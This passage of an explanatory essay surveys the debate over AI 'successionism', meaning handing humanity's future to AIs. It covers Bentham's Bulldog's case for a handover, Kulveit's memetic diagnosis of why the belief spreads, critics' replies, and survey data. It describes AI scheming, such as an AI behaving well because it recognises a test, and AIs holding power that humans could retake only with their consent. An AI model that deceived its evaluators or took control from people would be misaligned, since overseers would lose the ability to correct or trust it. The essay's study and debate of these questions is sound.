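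Much of the case depends on how much value moral mistakes could destroy or forgo. Totalists believe the best population is the one with the most total welfare. Critical-level theorists count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the resources of whole galaxies were used to build one theory's ideal world, that world might be worth about 1% of what was possible by the other's standard, or might even be bad. Philosophers have not settled such questions, and Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to ignore the answers even if an AI found them, as they mostly ignore the suffering of wild animals now.

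The essay compares three futures: one optimised for the right values, one that follows a compromise between reasonable values, and an unguided one, which is the likely result of leaving humans in control. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so the unguided future is worth less than 1% of the best. If so, and a failed handover were worth nothing, even a 2% chance of the best future would be worth more than human control. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble. But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If people can hand over later, with better evidence, an early handover has to be better than a later one as well as better than permanent human control.

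Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions to AIs only if there were strong evidence that they were not scheming. The AIs should also be skilled at philosophy, have stable preferences and be willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should be far more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. These conditions largely overlap with the checks on a worthy successor and raise the same difficulties. For example, one suggested sign that an AI is not scheming is consistently friendly behaviour when it has the chance to misbehave, but a scheming AI could behave the same way if it recognised that it was being tested.

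Philosophical skill may be even harder to verify. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, then asking the AI whether its conclusions are objectively true. But he also expects the right answers to look bizarre, so the philosophers could not judge the AI by whether its conclusions seem sensible. They would have to judge it by arguments they might not be able to follow, and could mistake a superhuman sophist for a superhuman philosopher, which is the confusion Kulveit warns about. Another proposal would require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan. That would help against a company that wanted to seize power, but less against an error the AIs shared, which is a risk because leading models already have similar preferences.

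The essay also responds to concerns about irreversibility and consent. It argues that leaving humans in charge can be irreversible too, because they might lock in bad institutions for a very long time, and that a legal procedure could allow humans to take power back from AIs. But the procedure would work only if the AIs honoured it, so people would again have to know in advance that the AIs' values would last.

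Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future minds to be digital and thinks denying them political rights would be a far greater injustice than letting humans lose their majority. The argument is strong if such minds come to exist and are conscious, but it does not show that people today have to create them. A society that expected its new members to outvote it could reasonably ask to be consulted before they were created.

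### Waiting for wiser humans

Kulveit wants a wiser humanity to make the decision. He thinks individual humans could become much smarter and wiser than they are now, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits.

Yudkowsky made a similar proposal as a guest on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in the January 2025 episode *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. As the title indicates, he proposed reaching advanced AI by first making humans more capable. An augmented person would start out with human motives, whereas an AI would have to acquire them from training.

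The obvious objection to waiting is that human biology changes far more slowly than AI. One of Kulveit's critics doubts that collective wisdom is improving quickly either, given how much conflict remains eight decades after the founding of the United Nations. Waiting is therefore realistic only if governments can stop or greatly slow AI development. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans will be too slow to manage a period of explosive technological change, but they would have far fewer urgent decisions to make if they stopped development.

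Another critic argues that delay is dangerous because, if there are many ways for a civilisation to destroy itself, humans will eventually find one even without AI, and nothing intelligent will be left. On this view, a powerful AI would at least survive, and might protect people too. This is a good reason not to wait forever, but the argument for building the AI soon assumes that a surviving AI would be worth having. If Yudkowsky is right about the fragility of value, most would not be.

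Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the compromise of leaving humans in charge with AI advisers, comparing it to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if everybody agrees on what counts as winning, as chess players do. People deciding on the future of humanity do not agree on this, and a veto protects them against an adviser with different aims as well as against bad advice.

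Augmented humans would raise some of the same verification problems, although nobody would seriously doubt that they were conscious, and people have long experience of judging human character. There would presumably also be many of them, with different opinions, living among everyone else. But greater intelligence would make them more persuasive as well as wiser, and enhancement might change their motives in ways that neither they nor their examiners noticed. People have also trusted the powerful before and been disappointed. The danger would grow with the size of the change and the amount of power others gave them, so small steps and shared power would help more with augmented humans than with a superintelligence that took charge all at once.

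Panickssery is unsure whether she would agree to edit herself, one gene at a time, into her own distant descendant, but she thinks she might if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. One commenter on her essay sees a risk in gradual enhancement too, because most people might decide, after long reflection, that having an unenhanced child was a form of abuse, and forbid it. People like Panickssery could then lose the future they wanted, even though humans had made the whole decision themselves.

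## Whether belief in succession spreads because it is convenient

The main text of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which Kulveit published in October 2025, is about why belief in succession spreads. He thinks it spreads mainly because it relieves discomfort, so good counter-arguments alone may not stop it. He sets aside whether the belief is true until an appendix, where he argues directly against a handover. But he does call successionist ideologies false and dangerous, and says they provide moral cover for evil.

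### How a comforting idea spreads

Kulveit treats ideas as memes, which people copy from one another. Some spread well because they are useful, like the rule about stopping at red lights, and others because they include an instruction to recruit new believers. He focuses on memes that resolve a conflict in the believer's mind.

Kulveit's explanation borrows from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to keep its errors small. A person can reduce those errors by learning something true, such as that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. But errors also arise when two of a person's beliefs lead to incompatible predictions. Kulveit understands cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's conduct, in this way. An idea that reconciles the two relieves the discomfort whether or not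 it is true. When many people share the same discomfort, they recombine familiar ideas, pass them on, and keep the versions that relieve it, without anyone having to design the result.

He finds five sources of tension around AI:

- Most people who build AI know the basic argument that humans would struggle to control far more powerful minds. They are helping to create such minds, and they also want to see themselves as good.
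- Much of what people value in themselves, such as their skill and their usefulness, may count for little beside better AIs. They start to grieve for it in advance.
- Extinction is dreadful to think about, so people welcome any reason to consider it unlikely, or not so bad.
- People want to be on the winning side, and AI looks like winning.
- Technology has made life better for several centuries, which is hard to square with the idea that the next technology could be a catastrophe.

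Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as AGI approaches. A story can relieve all of it only if the builders are heroes, they are on the right side of history, and the future turns out well.

An engineer at an AI company might take the risk seriously, spend her days making models more capable, and still think of herself as a decent person. She could tell herself that the danger is small, that her company is more careful than its rivals, or that she can do more for safety from the inside. Kulveit regards these as the more popular ways to resolve this tension. If none of them convinces her, she might instead accept a colleague's suggestion that AIs are humanity's children, and that good parents let their children take over. On that view, she is helping to bring up an heir, and humanity's loss of control is no longer a disaster she is helping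 to cause. The idea might comfort her enough that she repeats it to a friend with the same worry, who passes on a slightly more persuasive version. Both could be sincere without having checked whether the idea is true.

Most of the ideas the engineer hears will be old, and Kulveit sorts them into four groups. The first group devalues humanity by focusing on human cruelty, irrationality, or guilt about the environment. His example is a tweet by Faggella: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". The second group raises the status of AI. People who grew up admiring the civil rights movement are receptive to the claim that defending humanity is a kind of bigotry. The roboticist Hans Moravec was already calling future machines our "mind children" in the 1980s.

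The third group makes succession seem inevitable. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize to automate work, wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to do it. The fourth group celebrates power and the victory of the strong over the weak. It reminds Kulveit of Nietzsche and of the Italian Futurists, some of whom became fascists, and he thinks that people who know fascism only as cartoon villainy have forgotten how to argue against it. These ideas would do little to ease the engineer's conscience, but they might appeal to someone who mainly fears being on the losing side.

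Kulveit adds that AIs now spread some of these ideas themselves. AI personas that claim to be conscious often talk about human-AI partnership and offer grand theories of history. Ordinary assistants such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 grant that succession is possible in theory but emphasise protecting humans. The message is usually about partnership or cosmic evolution, which is softer than a call to replace humans. Kulveit says the overall effect is unclear.

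As a modest remedy, he hopes that people who know about the pressure will become suspicious when a surprisingly elegant answer also makes them the hero. He also wants better pro-human ideas, because he thinks insisting that AIs are incapable, or that they could never matter morally, will not work.

### L Rudolf L's cultural explanation

L Rudolf L also thinks that successionism fills an unmet need, but he looks for its sources in things people admire. He begins with San Francisco, where residents see homelessness and an ineffective local government alongside driverless cars and beautiful scenery. He suggests that living there makes it easy to conclude that everything human is failing and everything else is wonderful.

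He then blames a habit of trusting procedure over judgement. Institutions have often responded to bad decisions by adding rules, review boards and credentials, which protect officials from blame for bad outcomes as long as they followed the process. Letting an AI decide is the extreme form of this habit, because then nobody has to answer for the choice.

He considers the deepest source to be a reverence for mathematics, which he says he shares and calls neo-Pythagoreanism, after the ancient cult of number. A gifted child discovers in mathematics a world that is purer than everyday life, rewards discipline and gives real power over matter. As an adult, the same person may start to assume that moral questions also have clean answers outside human life. L Rudolf L objects that facts about how the universe works do not settle what ought to happen. Finding mathematics beautiful is evidence that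 a mind contemplating it has value, but not that mathematics would have value if no mind existed to contemplate it.

Finally, he points to moral abstraction, which means looking past particular differences to something more general. People came to extend concern to women, other races and animals in this way. He considers this one of civilisation's great achievements, but thinks successionists take it too far when they look past humanity altogether.

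Kulveit's engineer wants to stop feeling guilty, but L Rudolf L's mathematician may never have felt guilty. L Rudolf L's account can therefore explain believers who have nothing to do with building AI, and it helps explain why some people settle on succession when easier excuses are available. It is less good at explaining where believers have worked, since Moravec worked in Pittsburgh and Sutton has spent much of his career in Alberta. L Rudolf L offers his history to explain the belief, and says that having a history does not discredit an idea.

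### Objections to the diagnosis

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting under *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, agreed that memetic forces are powerful and that people underrate them. But he thought the post was a small step backwards because it tied a general theory to one side of a dispute. He also called it bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments. He would have preferred a neutral post on how such ideologies work, which both sides could accept, followed by a second rebutting successionism and a third explaining why it spreads.

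Ngo added that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. Another reader wondered whether believing that doom is very likely might be comfortable, since further bad news hardly hurts and failure is less one's own fault. A third cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that AI risk appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight. Safety researchers can also see themselves as heroes, and their careers and friendships can depend on the danger being real.

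Kulveit largely accepted the parallel. He said he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom, and notes on it, but thought that subject was less neglected. In his experience, readers do not see the point of an abstract account without a case study. He added that any example would have been controversial, because explaining an ideology in this way tends to weaken it. He conceded that he could have used several examples. That would have answered part of Ngo's complaint, but not the part about order, because the rebuttals would still have come last and been brief.

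Another commenter thought Kulveit had neglected sincere reasoning. The commenter argued that many people reach their views on succession by thinking about consciousness, value and the long-run future, and that if comfort explained nearly all belief, it would undermine Kulveit's beliefs too. Kulveit answered that he makes no such claim about belief in general. He singles out successionism because it does not help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, so its spread needs some other explanation. He doubts that good arguments explain it. He says that ethics and futurism are so difficult that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. He accepts that some believers have reasoned rigorously, but guesses that they are few.

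The difficulty of ethics also lets his side, the opponents of succession, find profound-sounding reasons for what they already wanted. And some arguments for succession start from principles that people adopted for other purposes. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to succession, describes one of these arguments. Total utilitarians give no priority to any species, so if AIs could produce more happiness than humans from each unit of resources, they would conclude that AIs should get the resources, even all of them. A utilitarian who already gives money to improve the lives of shrimp can reach this conclusion without any guilt to relieve.

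AI Frontiers argues that people shaping AI at the leading companies hold such views sincerely, and that this makes them more dangerous. Its evidence is mostly personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it concedes that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction. The conclusion of the argument for succession follows from its premises, so a critic has to dispute a premise rather than explain the believer's motives.

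Some readers doubted that the tension exists. One thought that successionists mostly never feel the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because they assume from the start that progress is good. Kulveit lists faith in progress as a source of tension, but for these people it would prevent the tension. A self-described successionist said that he does not work in AI and so lacks the temptations Kulveit describes. His objection applies only to the builder's dilemma, because the other four tensions can affect anybody.

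### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. An engineer who accepts succession to ease her conscience may still be right, just as a patient who believes a good diagnosis because it is comforting may really be well. Finding out requires examining the arguments, as a doctor would examine the patient.

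Why people hold a belief affects how strongly its popularity supports it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers who judged only by the arguments would accept succession 60% of the time if it were good and 20% of the time if it were not. An engineer's agreement would then be three times as likely if succession were good. Now suppose that half of the engineers accept it for comfort regardless, while the rest still judge by the arguments. The chance that an engineer agrees becomes 80% if succession is good and 60% if it is not, a ratio of only 4 to 3. Agreement is still evidence, but much weaker evidence, and it is weaker again if the engineers got the idea from each other, because their judgments are then not independent.

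If belief in succession spreads because it is convenient, the eminence of supporters like Sutton or Page, or the number of insiders at a symposium, is a weaker reason to take succession seriously. This doesn't affect the strength of Faggella's argument from evolution. The same caution applies to the belief that humans should keep the future, since humans have an obvious interest in holding it. It doesn't apply to Kulveit's appeal to consent, which depends on what people want rather than on whether they are right.

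### Testing the theory

One critic of Kulveit complained that people have always said their opponents' ideas spread because they are convenient, and that scientific-sounding words like "memetics" add authority to the claim without any test that could prove it false. This is a fair criticism of the essay, which contains no experiment or survey. The theory also doesn't predict that successionism will win, since Kulveit lists several other excuses that would serve the same purpose.

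But the claim that tension grows with closeness to AI development is testable. If it is true, acceptance of succession should be more common among AI developers than among similar people in other fields, and it should tend to begin after developers start the work.

The second point is hard to settle, as an online argument about an essay by the founders of Mechanize shows. A critic said the essay was how smart people think when they do evil things and find reasons why they are the heroes. Another reader objected that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. The critic then produced a comment from about 2023 in which Barnett described humans gradually ceding power to AIs, said it would be very bad if this ended in disempowerment or extinction, and was unsure how to prevent it. Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than this suggested. He still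 objects to AIs taking power by force, and thinks a peaceful and lawful transfer would probably be good or at least neutral. The exchange is consistent with Kulveit's theory, but also with Barnett having simply refined his opinion.

Testing the first point would require asking developers and comparable outsiders the same question about replacement, and no published survey appears to have done so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but its questions on extinction were about how likely AI is to cause it, not whether it would be acceptable.

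The available figures for the industry are estimates by Critch, the researcher who named successionism. In 2024 he wrote, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. The motives he listed include misanthropy, love for an AI partner and selfishness, so he does not attribute the attitude to a single cause. AI Frontiers also cites his estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because they believe AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they believe it will be morally superior.

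Surveys of the public are more relevant to the question. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked small samples whether human extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
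| US, 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

Most respondents imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, and the question did not mention a successor, so some might have answered differently if asked about a painless handover to happy AIs.

Polls have also measured attitudes to AI control. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans and 25% were not concerned at all, though the unconcerned may just think it won't happen. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people still preferred that humans make consequential decisions. Wider use of AI has therefore not made people generally want it to rule them, though this may not be true of the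 people who build it.

Critch's estimates for the industry are not obviously higher than the figures for the public. Between 6% and 10% of the people in Coleman's samples called extinction good, and 30% to 34% declined to call it bad. The questions are too different to compare properly, and AI workers may hide their views. AI Frontiers mentions an xAI employee who said he left the company because of his posts about his stance on AI philosophy. If that is a common risk, surveys of the industry will tend to undercount successionists, and the belief may be comfortable to hold in private but inconvenient to express.
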